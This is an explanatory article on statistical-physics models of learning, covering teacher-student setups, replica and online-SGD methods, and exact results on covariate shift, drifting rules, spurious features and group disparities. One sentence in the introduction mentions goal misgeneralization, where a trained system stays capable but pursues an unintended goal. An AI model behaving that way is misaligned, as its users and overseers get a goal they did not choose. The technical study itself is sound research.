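# Distribution shift, spurious correlations and bias in exactly solvable learning models

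## What is an exactly solvable learning model, and what can shift in it?

An exactly solvable learning model is a learning problem simple enough that theorists can compute its typical error, as the dimension of the data grows, from a few equations instead of simulating training. Physicists began solving neural network models this way in the 1980s, and statisticians who study high-dimensional data have since joined them. The simplest models assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Others relax this assumption so that researchers can study what happens when test data differ from training data (distribution shift), when a feature predicts the label in training but not afterwards (spurious correlation), or when one classifier serves two groups of people unequally well (bias). A related problem in AI safety research is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system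 stays capable in a new setting but acts as if pursuing a goal other than the intended one.

Statistical physics explains the bulk properties of a material, such as its magnetisation, from the laws that govern its particles, which are too numerous to follow one by one. The weights of a neural network are also too numerous to follow individually. The training data correspond to the impurities in a disordered magnet, which are random but stay fixed while everything else adjusts. In *Neural networks*, Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) date the modern use of these methods to 1982, when John Hopfield proposed a network that stores patterns as stable states and estimated that it could hold about 0.14 random patterns per neuron. Six years later, Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida asked how many patterns a network could store with the best possible choice of weights. They considered the volume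 of all weight settings that get every pattern right and found that, for real-valued weights, this volume typically shrinks to zero at two patterns per weight.

A solvable model fixes the data distribution and yields the expected error, averaged over all the training sets that distribution could produce. A worst-case bound holds for every distribution in some large class, so it often lies far above the observed error. *Learning curves for Soft Margin Classifiers* draws this contrast. The solvable model's error curve can be compared directly with experimental results, but it belongs to the assumed distribution, and applying it to others takes a separate argument. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count solvable models as the first of five strands of an emerging theory and compare them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom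 in physics. They also concede that each of the nonlinear models captures only part of how real networks learn.

### Teacher, student and overlap

A model of learning, as opposed to storage, needs a rule to learn. In the teacher-student setup, this is a fixed rule called the teacher, whose labels are correct by definition. The simplest teacher is a list of d weights, w\*, which labels a random input x by the sign of w\*·x. The student receives n labelled examples and adjusts its own weights w to label new inputs the same way. Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift*, warn against confusing this setup with knowledge distillation, where the teacher is itself a trained network that only approximates the target.

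With thousands of weights on each side, one might expect the student's error to depend on all of them. It depends on two numbers:

Q = w·w/d and R = w·w\*/d.

Q measures the length of the student's weight vector, and R measures its overlap with the teacher's. Physicists call such quantities order parameters. Suppose the entries of x are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the teacher is scaled so that w\*·w\*/d = 1. Q and R then determine how often the student is wrong on new inputs. The student's output depends on w·x and the teacher's on w\*·x. These two sums are jointly Gaussian, and Q and R determine their variances and correlation. The probability that their signs disagree is arccos(R/√Q)/π, which is the angle between the two weight vectors as a fraction of 180°. If the cosine of that angle is 0.9, the student gets about 14% of new inputs wrong, regardless of d.

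Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, require that there be few such quantities and that a closed set of equations for them predict performance throughout learning. Larger networks need more of these quantities. For a student and a teacher with two hidden units each and 1,000 inputs, ten numbers replace the student's 2,002 weights.

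At any finite size, Q and R vary from one training set to the next. Theorists remove this variation by taking the proportional limit, in which n and d both grow while the ratio n/d stays fixed. The fluctuations of Q and R then vanish, so one value of each describes nearly every training set. The ratio is held fixed because the student would learn almost nothing if d grew while n did not, and a student of the same form as the teacher would learn the rule perfectly if n grew much faster than d. The limit can be a good approximation at finite size. Straat and colleagues found excellent agreement between their limiting equations and simulations with only 100 input dimensions.

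### The end of training and the path to it

Most of the exact results come from two methods, one for calculating the outcome of training to convergence and one for tracking how the model changes during training.

The first is the replica method. Suppose the student minimises a training loss over its n examples, perhaps with a ridge penalty, an added term that punishes large weights. The theorist wants the Q and R of the minimiser. The calculation starts from the partition function Z, a sum over all possible weight vectors that counts those with low loss most heavily. Its logarithm contains the answer, but the logarithm depends on the training set, and averaging a logarithm over random training sets is very hard. Averaging a whole-number power Z^k is much easier, because Z^k describes k copies, or replicas, of the student facing the same data. The trick is the identity

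log Z = lim (Z^k − 1)/k as k → 0.

One computes the average for positive whole numbers k, finds a formula in k, and then takes the limit as k goes to zero, treating k as a real number.

Nothing guarantees that last step, so *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (2025) describes the procedure as heuristic, but notes that rigorous proofs have often confirmed its results later. *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) calls it "non-rigorous yet exact" and checks its formulas against simulation. In 2018, mathematicians fully proved the replica result for the simplest teacher and student, in the case where the student makes optimal use of the data.

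The calculation produces a small system of equations. Solving it gives Q and R, and from them the test error, as functions of n/d, the penalty and the settings of the data. The method is cleanest when the loss is convex, because training then has only one solution to reach. Non-convex networks are harder. Gabrié and colleagues report that in shallow non-convex networks, the most numerous zero-error solutions are not the ones that efficient algorithms find, so a calculation dominated by the most numerous solutions can describe a student that those algorithms would not produce. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024) extends the method to autoencoders and attention mechanisms with a small number of hidden units, but the method still can't handle general deep networks.

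The second method follows online stochastic gradient descent, in which the student sees each example once, makes one small correction and never returns to it. A linear case shows the whole procedure. Let the teacher output w\*·x/√d and the student w·x/√d, with no sign taken. After each example, training changes w by

(η/√d) × (teacher's output − student's output) × x,

where η is the learning rate. Take the product of that change with w\*, divide by d and average over the random input: R changes by η(1 − R)/d. A single example therefore barely moves R, while d examples move it appreciably. If t stands for the number of examples divided by d, the step-by-step rule becomes a pair of differential equations as d grows:

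dR/dt = η(1 − R)

dQ/dt = 2η(R − Q) + η²(1 − 2R + Q).

The mean squared error is E = 1 − 2R + Q, and combining the two equations gives dE/dt = −η(2 − η)E. The error falls exponentially for any learning rate η below 2 and grows exponentially above it. At η = 1, about 5% of the initial error remains after 3d examples.

Richer models follow the same steps and produce longer equations. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) credits Biehl, Schwarze, Saad, Solla and Riegler with the classic versions for networks with a hidden layer. Rigorous proofs also came later for these models. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) proves for a linear student that, as d grows, the order parameters in actual training stay close to the solution of the equations over any fixed interval of t.

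Because every example is new, the online equations omit the effects of reusing a limited training set, including over-fitting. The replica calculation includes those effects but does not show what the student learned first. Equations for repeated passes over the same data exist, but Gabrié and colleagues describe them as much more complicated.

### Four departures from the standard setting

Here p(x) is the distribution of inputs and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies the common kinds of shift by which part of the joint distribution changes, and the same classification works for solvable models.

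Under **covariate shift**, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. A hospital might train a classifier on scans of younger patients and use it on older ones, for whom the same scan still indicates the same disease. In teacher-student terms, w\* stays the same, but the test inputs vary more than the training inputs in some directions and less in others. The linear student's test error becomes (w − w\*)·Σ(w − w\*)/d, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test inputs. A difference between w and w\* that added little error in training can add much more at test time if it lies along a direction in which the test inputs vary widely.

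**A changed labelling rule.** The teacher can also change during training. Straat and colleagues call this real drift, and use "virtual drift" for changes in the data that leave the target alone. In their regression model the teacher's weights take a tiny random step with every example, so their overlap with the starting weights decays as e^(−δt). This adds a single term, −δR, to the equation for R. In the linear case above, R then settles at η/(η + δ) instead of 1. With η = 1 and δ = 0.1 the error levels off at about 0.18, and further training does not reduce it. An older paper, *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning of Drifting Concepts* by Vicente, Kinouchi and Caticha, derived the best generalisation possible when the teacher changes over time.

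**Unequal sub-populations.** A model can be less accurate on one group than on another even if nothing changes between training and test. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues give the example of drug trials, which long included too few women, and women went on to suffer more side effects. In their Teacher-Mixture model, each of two sub-populations has its own linear teacher, and a single student has to compromise between the two rules. The average error can be low even when the error on one group is high. There is a shift in the usual sense only if the groups' shares differ between training and test. The average error then changes, although the student's error on each group stays the same.

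**A spurious feature whose correlation breaks.** Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, recall a network trained to tell cows from camels that relied on the background, such as green pasture for cows, more than on the animal's shape. They also discuss a dataset of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the digit in training but not at test time. Group imbalance alone would not produce this. *Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes the two. In a spurious correlation, the attribute is correlated with the label in training even after one accounts for the core feature, on which the true label depends, but it no longer is at test time.

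This last case can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, and a distinction from Ahuja and colleagues shows which. If the shape of a digit contains everything the image reveals about its label, colour adds nothing once the shape is known. Recolouring the digits then leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so the broken correlation is formally a covariate shift. If the shape leaves some doubt that colour helps to resolve, recolouring changes p(y|x), which is a concept shift. Sources disagree about how to classify the case, and *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for learning on graphs, treats it as concept shift, which is right only in the second situation. The two situations need different explanations of why a student uses colour at all.

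### An illustration with two features

The following illustrative problem is not based on a real dataset. It belongs to the second situation, in which the core feature does not fully determine the label.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The spurious feature equals y except in the minority group, where it equals −y. The minority fraction is p = 0.05. Generating both features from the label keeps the arithmetic short. The first feature counts as core because only its relation to the label is guaranteed to hold everywhere.

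Suppose a linear student minimises the squared error with unlimited data and no penalty. The only ingredients are averages. The core feature has mean square 2 and the spurious feature mean square 1. Their average products with the label are 1 and 0.9, and the average product of the two features is also 0.9. The best weights a (core) and b (spurious) therefore solve

2a + 0.9b = 1

0.9a + b = 0.9,

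which gives a ≈ 0.16 and b ≈ 0.76. The student leans on the spurious feature almost five times as heavily as on the core one.

This is harmless when the two features agree. When the spurious feature points to the wrong label, the student classifies correctly only if the core feature's noise exceeds 3.7 standard deviations toward the correct label, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. The table compares this student with three other classifiers, the last of which is the most accurate possible for the training distribution.

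| Classifier | Training distribution | Majority group | Minority group | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Spurious feature only | 95% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Least squares on both | 95% | nearly 100% | about 0.01% | 5% |
| Most accurate possible | 96% | 99% | 32% | 35% |

In the last column, the spurious feature equals −y in 95% of cases. The least-squares student was 95% accurate in training but is wrong 95% of the time here, even though the core feature is just as informative as before.

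Nothing went wrong in training. The student had unlimited data, reached the exact minimum and had no penalty that favoured a shortcut, so more examples from the same distribution would not help. Least squares relies on the spurious feature somewhat too much, as the bottom row shows, but even the ideal classifier for the training distribution misclassifies two thirds of the minority. If the correlation were certain to last, it would be right to use the spurious feature, since ignoring it lowers accuracy by 11 points.

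The noise in the core feature drives the result. If that noise has variance σ² and r = 1 − 2p, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is rσ²/(1 − r²). Reducing σ² to 0.1 lowers the ratio from 4.7 to about 0.5 and raises minority accuracy from almost zero to 95%. *Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a more general theorem with a similar conclusion. Roughly, ordinary training is guaranteed to yield usable core features only when the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one.

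Whether a model relies on the spurious feature also depends on the kind of noise. In the illustration, the spurious feature receives weight because it holds information about the label that the core feature lacks. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study labels that depend on the core feature plus noise unrelated to the spurious feature. In that setting, least squares with no penalty and enough examples to fix the weights does not, on average, rely on the spurious feature. They show that adding a ridge penalty introduces this reliance.

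Limited data can do the same. With fewer examples than features, many weight vectors fit the training set perfectly. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives a case in which the shortest of these vectors uses the spurious feature, because one moderate weight on it replaces larger weights on other features. A network can also learn the spurious feature first. According to a theorem in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), the output of a two-layer network early in training depends almost entirely on the spurious feature if that feature is much less noisy, relative to its strength, than the core feature. This holds even when the core feature predicts the label better. How long such a phase lasts depends on the model. In one setting of the linear model that Jain and colleagues solve,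 the phase ends and the student becomes almost perfectly aligned with the teacher.

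## How does the error change when only the inputs shift?

Ordinary least squares gives the shortest complete answer. Let each label be the output of a linear teacher, w\*·x/√d, plus noise of variance σ². The student is linear too, and takes the weights with the smallest squared error on n training examples, with no penalty. The inputs are Gaussian, with covariance matrix Σ_train in training and Σ_test at test time, and the teacher stays the same throughout. If n is greater than d + 1, the student's expected excess error (its squared error beyond the label noise) is

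σ² · tr(Σ_train⁻¹Σ_test) / (n − d − 1),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derive this formula as a warm-up for a harder model. It is exact at any finite size.

Label noise scatters the student's weights around the teacher's, most widely along directions in which the training inputs barely vary, because the examples hold little information about those weights. The factor Σ_train⁻¹ in the formula describes this scatter. The factor Σ_test appears because, as the introduction explained, an error in a weight raises the test error more along directions in which the test inputs vary more. If both matrices are diagonal, the trace is the sum over directions of the test variance divided by the training variance.

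Suppose n = 2d. Half the directions have variance 1 in training and 0.1 at test, and the other half have 0.1 in training and 1 at test. Without the shift, every ratio of test to training variance is 1, the trace is d, and the excess error is about σ². With the shift, half the ratios are 0.1 and half are 10. Their average is 5.05, so the excess error rises to about 5σ². The shift changes neither the true rule nor the total variance of the inputs. Nearly all of the extra error comes from the directions that hardly varied in training.

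A shift can also reduce the error. If the test inputs had variance 1.1 in the well-explored directions and none in the others, their total variance would again be the same, but the excess error would fall to about 0.55σ².

More data lowers the error with and without the shift, and the ratio between the two errors stays at 5.05 for every n. This shift slows learning but doesn't set a lower limit on the error. The exception is when the training inputs have no variance along some direction. Σ_train then has no inverse, so the formula fails, and no number of examples is enough to learn the weight along that direction.

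### The mismatch term in kernel regression

Least squares with n > d has no systematic error, because the student's weights equal the teacher's on average. Penalised and more flexible students do have systematic error, and a shift affects it differently. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used the replica method to compute the error of one such student, kernel regression. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Kernel regression is relevant to neural networks because a very wide network can train almost exactly like kernel regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

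Given a training distribution, a kernel splits the true function into components φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which are uncorrelated over the training inputs and have mean square 1. Component i has a coefficient aᵢ in the true function and a strength kᵢ in the kernel, and the student learns strong components first. After n examples the part of component i that it has still not learned is, on average,

bᵢ = κaᵢ / (nkᵢ + κ).

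Here κ is an effective penalty. It solves κ = λ + κ ∑ᵢ kᵢ/(nkᵢ + κ), so it can be positive even when the ridge penalty λ is zero.

The test distribution enters only through the overlap matrix O, whose entry Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢφⱼ over the test inputs. Without a shift, O is the identity matrix. The expected test error, leaving out noise in the test labels, is

E = ∑ᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼbᵢbⱼ + [γ′/(1 − γ)] · (σ² + ∑ᵢ bᵢ²),

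where γ = ∑ᵢ nkᵢ²/(nkᵢ + κ)², and γ′ is the same sum with each term multiplied by Oᵢᵢ. The first part of E is the cost of what the student has not learned. The second part is the cost of its variation from one training set to the next. As a check, take a linear kernel with λ = 0 and n > d. Then κ and every bᵢ vanish, and E becomes σ² · tr(Σ_train⁻¹Σ_test)/(n − d), which is the least-squares formula up to a 1 that makes no difference in high dimension.

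The mismatch term is the error under the shift minus the error without it. For noiseless labels, it equals ∑ᵢⱼ O′ᵢⱼbᵢbⱼ, with O′ = O − [(1 − γ′)/(1 − γ)] · I. O′ can have negative eigenvalues, and the shift lowers the error if the unlearned part of the function lies along the corresponding eigenvectors. Roughly, a shift lowers the error if the test inputs rarely involve what the student has yet to learn, and raises it if they often do.

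Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images of eights and nines from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept the training distribution uniform and adjusted the probability of each image at test time, using gradient descent on the predicted error to find a helpful shift and gradient ascent to find a harmful one. Images that were likely under the helpful distribution were unlikely under the harmful one. The predicted learning curves matched those of both kernel regression and a trained network with 2,000 hidden units per layer. With more steps of descent, however, the helpful test distribution concentrated around a single image on which the student already had a low error.

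In their reverse experiment, which is closer to a real decision, they fixed a uniform test distribution and looked for the best distribution from which to draw 30 training images. The best one favoured typical digits, near the centre of their class, and gave a lower error than training on the test distribution itself, but only for small training sets. A distribution optimised for a few examples put almost all its weight on about that many images, so drawing more examples from it soon stopped helping. When they optimised for 1,000 examples, the likely and unlikely images no longer looked different from each other.

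A linear case shows the trade-off. Inputs have 120 dimensions, and the teacher has large weights in 40 of them, small weights in 20 and none in the rest. With fewer than 60 examples, it is better to train on inputs that vary only in the 40 directions with large weights than on inputs that vary in all 60 relevant ones, because the student has fewer weights to estimate. However, the student never learns the 20 small weights, which leaves a permanent error. A mismatched training set is therefore useful when examples are few, but designing one requires knowing the test distribution. Canatar and colleagues list that requirement among the limits of their theory, along with its restriction to networks that behave like kernels.

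### Hard and easy shifts

The overlap matrix gives the effect of one shift on one student. Tripuraneni and colleagues asked whether some shifts are worse for a whole family of students. They studied random-feature regression, which uses a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while ridge regression fits the second. The number of random features, N, measures the size of the model. They derived exact formulas for the error when N, n and d grow in proportion, and these agreed well with simulations at d = 512. In this limit the model can learn only the linear part of any rule, so they used a linear teacher whose random weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction.

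For each principal direction of the training inputs, let v be the training variance and u the test variance. A shift is hard if u/v never rises as v increases and the total variance does not shrink from training to test. The test inputs then put relatively more weight on directions in which the training inputs vary less. The swap of variances in the least-squares example is a hard shift. A shift is easy if u/v never falls as v increases and the total variance does not grow. The same comparison can rank two shifts.

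If the total variance is the same in training and test and the label noise is small enough, a harder shift never gives a lower error, whatever the number of features or the activation function. For ReLU features, which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero, this holds for noise up to about 36% of the average input variance. Above that level, an easier shift can give a higher error than a harder one, though a well-chosen ridge penalty prevented this in the calculations.

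Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked by severity independently of the model. Tripuraneni and colleagues construct two shifts that rearrange the same four variances in different ways. Which one produces the larger error depends on the number of features and the activation function. A model-independent ranking exists only when the differences between the shifts follow a consistent pattern across directions, and real shifts may not meet this condition.

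### Larger models under shift

Adding features to an over-parameterised model (here, N > n) also helps under shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, with a vanishing penalty and equal total variance, neither the error on shifted data nor the difference between the errors with and without a hard shift ever rises as N grows past n.

Both results follow from the way N enters the formulas. Once N exceeds n, the number of features appears only in the factor n/(N − n). Every test distribution therefore has an error of the form

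E = A + B · n/(N − n),

where A and B depend on the distribution but not on N. A hard shift raises B, so the difference between the two errors shrinks as N grows. It shrinks towards the difference between the two values of A, which is usually not zero.

The table gives the results of their equations for the earlier example, with n = 2d, ReLU features and label noise σ² = 0.1. The teacher's weights have variance 1, so always predicting zero gives an error of 0.55 with or without the shift.

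| Student | Error without shift | Error with variances swapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.100 | 0.505 | 0.405 |
| Random features, N = 2n | 0.257 | 0.580 | 0.323 |
| Random features, N = 11n | 0.083 | 0.281 | 0.198 |
| Random features, N without limit | 0.064 | 0.248 | 0.184 |

With twice as many features as examples (N = 2n), the student has a higher error on the shifted data than a constant guess of zero. Adding enough features brings its error below that of the constant guess. However, the shift multiplies the student's error by 2.3 at N = 2n and by 3.9 in the limit of infinitely many features. The larger model is therefore more robust if robustness means a small difference between the shifted and unshifted errors, which is the measure the theorem uses, but less robust if it means a small ratio between them.

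The benefit of adding features also depends on the total variance staying the same. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that adding features eventually increased the error when they used an unusual activation function, x·exp(−x²), and test inputs with a quarter of the training variance. Relative to input size, the features respond more strongly to these smaller inputs than to the training inputs, so the student overestimates the teacher's weights. Tuning the penalty removed the increase.

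### The straight line and its exceptions

The form of E makes the shifted and unshifted errors both linear in n/(N − n), so they are linear in each other. In a plot of shifted error against unshifted error, models with different numbers of features therefore fall on a straight line. Its slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. In the example above, the slope is 1.7.

Experimenters had already seen such lines. Tripuraneni and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Recht and colleagues that an extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test set of CIFAR-10, an image-classification benchmark, tended to come with 1.7 points on a newly collected one. The two slopes agree by coincidence. Tripuraneni and colleagues also replotted published results for ImageNet, a larger benchmark. The slope was above 1 for images turned grey and below 1 for images on which human annotators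 agreed, as the theory would suggest if greying is a hard shift and selecting clear images is an easy one. The match is only qualitative, because the theorem is about squared error in one family of models that differ only in size, while the experiments compare the classification accuracy of many architectures. In the theory, the line also bends sharply when N < n, although a small ridge penalty hardly changes it.

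Later work has confirmed the pattern on many benchmarks and found conditions that break it. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a strong linear correlation across common shift benchmarks and builds on a way to check for it without labels from the new distribution. The check uses the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other. These rates fall on a line exactly when the models' accuracies do, and the two lines have the same slope and intercept.

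Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and nuisance features together can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift negative. They also proved a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under such conditions. Similar factors appear in the least-squares formula, where noise scatters the weights along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. These weight errors add little to the prediction error until the test inputs vary in those directions.

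A simulation in *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) gives an extreme case. Over 100 trials, a model that used a confounding feature had an average error of 14% on familiar data and 75% on shifted data, while a model that used a transferable feature had 33% and 32%. Selecting by accuracy on familiar data would have favored the model that did much worse on shifted data. The kinds of mistake were more informative, because the transferable model's wrong answers were closer to the correct class in a hierarchy of classes than the other model's were.

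The slope in the random-feature theorem is never negative, so the theorem does not cover these reversals. All the students on its line learn from the same kind of features and differ only in how many they have. The theorem does not imply that students that rely on different features from one another would also fall on a line.

### The best ridge penalty

Dobriban and Wager (2018) showed that when there is no shift and the teacher favours no direction, the best ridge penalty is d/n divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. This penalty is always positive. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) worked out when a shift makes the best penalty negative. A negative penalty enlarges the student's weights instead of shrinking them.

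Under covariate shift, the best penalty stays positive if the teacher's weights favour no direction, or if n > d. It can turn negative if d > n and the test inputs vary most along the directions in which the teacher's weights are large. A student with fewer examples than dimensions underestimates the weights even with no penalty. If the training inputs vary equally in all directions, it recovers on average only a fraction n/d of each weight. This shortfall adds more to the test error when the test inputs vary most along the directions with large weights, so a negative penalty can lower the total error by reducing the shortfall, even though it adds noise. Patil and colleagues also prove that, with the best penalty for the test distribution, the error never rises as n/d grows, with or without a shift. The error can rise if the penalty is poorly chosen.

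People usually tune the penalty on data like the training data. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared this with tuning on the shifted data. For models with fewer features than examples and a hard shift, the best penalty on the shifted data was far larger than the best penalty on data like the training data. For very wide models, when the training and shifted inputs have equal total variance, the best penalty no longer depends on the shift, so both ways of tuning give the same result. The best penalty can also be negative in this case, because the nonlinear features already act like a penalty. Tuning has a limited effect in any case. In the last row of the table, the best penalty lowers the error on shifted data only from 0.25 to 0.23.

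A penalty also makes the result of training depend on the input distribution, even with unlimited data. *TRACE* (2026) illustrates this with ridge regression on inputs with mean zero and variance 1, where the student's weights equal the teacher's divided by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.5, each of the student's weights is two thirds of the teacher's. If the mean of the training inputs were one standard deviation from zero in some direction, the student's weight along that direction would be four fifths of the teacher's. Without a penalty, the student would equal the teacher in both cases.

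These results assume one covariance matrix for all the training data. *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data* (Dabo and Bigot, 2026) lets the variances differ from one example to the next, as they do when the data mix several classes. It also allows a different set of variances at test time. Its formulas closely matched simulations in which Gaussian inputs had the pixel variances of the ten MNIST digits. However, the simulated inputs lacked the correlations between neighbouring pixels in real images. The experiment also did not test a shift, because the mix of digits was the same in training and test.

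### When the rule changes as well

Physicists such as Vicente, Kinouchi and Caticha studied changing rules long before most of this work on changing inputs. In the drifting-teacher model from the introduction, with learning rate η and drift rate δ, setting the derivatives of R and Q to zero gives the error at which the student settles:

E = 2δ / [(η + δ)(2 − η)].

The best learning rate η is 1 − δ/2. With δ = 0.1, lowering the rate from this optimum of 0.95 to 0.1 almost triples the error, to 0.53. As η approaches zero, the error approaches 1, the error of a student that always predicts zero. Gradually lowering the learning rate here leaves the student with an outdated rule, although it is good practice when the rule is fixed and noisy.

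Recent papers mostly consider a single change between training and test, which statisticians call posterior drift. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, studies it in forecasts of stock returns, where the signal is weak and the relation between returns and economic indicators changes over time. The paper compares random-feature ridge regression with a forecast of zero. If the ridge penalty is too small, the regression does worse than the zero forecast at every signal-to-noise ratio. With a larger penalty, it does better only when the ratio exceeds a threshold that depends on the penalty, and posterior drift raises that threshold.

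Knowing the old rule can be worse than knowing nothing. Suppose the new teacher's weights are c times the old ones. A student that learned the old rule perfectly has an error proportional to (1 − c)², while always predicting zero gives an error proportional to c². The student's error is therefore larger if the signal drops below half its former strength. Laguerre finds that when the signal weakens after training, the distortion of the model's relative error grows with the number of features, whereas Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that over-parameterisation helps under covariate shift.

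Which result applies can depend on which variables the data include. Laguerre cites an argument by Liu and colleagues that posterior drift may be more common than covariate shift in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden confounders. If the distribution of a relevant but missing variable shifts, the relation between the remaining columns and the label can change even though the rule relating all the variables to the label has not.

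### What covariate shift leaves out

The errors in this section are averages over one test distribution, so they do not show how a student's error varies between groups within it. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave performance across several groups to future work.

Covariate shift also leaves out misleading features, because the teacher's weights are equally correct before and after the shift. The student's mistakes come from limited data or from a penalty, and the shift changes only how much they add to the test error. With enough examples in every direction, least squares without a penalty recovers the rule, and the shift then adds no error. The two-feature student in the introduction failed even with unlimited data because the spurious feature's relation to the label reversed. A change in the inputs alone can break a correlation between a core feature and an irrelevant one, which matters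 if a ridge penalty has led the student to use both. But as long as the rule is fixed and the student can represent it, the best predictor for the training data remains the best one after the shift.

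## How can the shape of the data make a classifier unfair?

The Teacher-Mixture model, which Sarao Mannelli and colleagues released in 2022 and published in *Physical Review E* in 2025, includes several causes that can make a classifier less accurate on one group of people than on another, and lets a theorist vary each one separately. One of them is the usual explanation, that the training data contain too few examples from the group with lower accuracy. In the model, training and test data come from the same distribution.

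### Two clouds and two rules

Each example belongs to group + with probability ρ and otherwise to group −. The inputs of each group form a Gaussian cloud with the same variance in every direction, Δ₊ for group + and Δ₋ for group −. Group + is centred at v/√d and group − at −v/√d, where the d entries of the shift vector v are random with variance 1.

The two centres are about 2 apart, however large d is, while a typical point lies √(Δd) from its own centre. With d = 1,000 and Δ = 0.5, a typical point is about 22 from its centre, so the clouds overlap heavily. Someone who knew v could still assign 92% of the points to the right group, because the points vary little along that direction compared with the distance between the centres. A student has to learn the direction from the data.

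Each group also has its own linear teacher. An example from group + receives the label

y = sign(w\*₊·x/√d + b\*₊),

and group − follows the same formula with weights w\*₋ and intercept b\*₋. Both weight vectors have length √d. Three numbers describe how the teachers and the shift vector lie relative to one another:

q_T = w\*₊·w\*₋/d, μ₊ = w\*₊·v/d and μ₋ = w\*₋·v/d.

The overlap q_T measures how similar the two teachers' rules are. If the clouds had the same centre and the intercepts were zero, the teachers would disagree on a fraction arccos(q_T)/π of inputs, which is about 20% at q_T = 0.8.

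The alignments μ₊ and μ₋ make the label correlate with the group. With zero intercepts, the share of positive labels is Φ(μ₊/√Δ₊) in group + and Φ(−μ₋/√Δ₋) in group −, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. If both alignments and both variances are 0.5, 76% of group + and 24% of group − have positive labels. The shares differ even if both groups follow the same rule, because their centres lie on opposite sides of its boundary.

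The possible sources of bias are therefore the groups' shares of the data, their variances and label frequencies, the similarity of their rules, the alignment of those rules with the shift vector, and the amount of data relative to the dimension.

### From the weights to each group's accuracy

The student is a single linear classifier with weights w and intercept b. It receives each example's input and label but not its group. Training minimises a convex loss summed over the n examples, plus the ridge penalty λ|w|²/2.

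Each group's accuracy depends on Q = w·w/d, the student's overlaps R₊ and R₋ with the two teachers, its intercept b, and its alignment with the shift vector, m = w·v/d. For a random member of group +, the teacher's output before taking the sign has mean μ₊ + b\*₊ and variance Δ₊. The student's output has mean m + b and variance Δ₊Q, and the covariance of the two outputs is Δ₊R₊. Both outputs are Gaussian, so these numbers determine the probability that their signs agree, which is the accuracy on group +. For group −, the means are −μ₋ + b\*₋ and −m + b. If all the means are zero, the arccos formula from the introduction applies.

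What remains is to find Q, m, R₊, R₋ and b at the end of training. In the proportional limit, the equations have two halves. The first half amounts to replacing the trained weights by

w = (A₊w\*₊ + A₋w\*₋ + Bv + √C · noise) / (λ + D),

where the noise is a vector of independent Gaussians with variance 1. The student is thus a blend of the two teachers, the shift vector and random error. Given the five coefficients, Q, m, R₊ and R₋ follow by taking dot products.

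The second half supplies the coefficients. It starts from the output that the student would give on one training example if it had trained on all the others. Adding the example moves that output toward the label, and minimising a function of one variable gives the size of the movement. The output moves more when the other examples leave the weights loosely determined, and another number in the equations measures this looseness. Averages over the examples of both groups, weighted by ρ and 1 − ρ and multiplied by n/d, then give A₊, A₋, B, C and D. These averages depend on Q, m, R₊, R₋ and b, so the solver starts from a guess and alternates between the two halves until the values stop changing.

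The derivation uses the replica method, so it is not a rigorous proof. But because the loss is convex, the simplest assumption, that all the replicas are statistically alike, is exact. Mathematicians have proved the replica results for several related convex models, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues expect that extending those proofs to their model would be long but straightforward. They did not write out the extension, but in simulations at different values of ρ, the accuracies of both groups matched the predicted curves.

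### Disparate impact as a ratio of accuracies

To measure bias against group +, they define disparate impact as

DI = (accuracy on group +) / (accuracy on group −),

and treat a value below 0.8 as a serious disparity. The threshold comes from US employment guidelines, but the ratio is not the usual one. Disparate impact in the fairness literature normally compares selection rates, the shares of each group that receive the favourable outcome. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, quote the standard definition, in which the favourable decision's probability in the protected group, divided by its probability in the majority, is at most 0.8.

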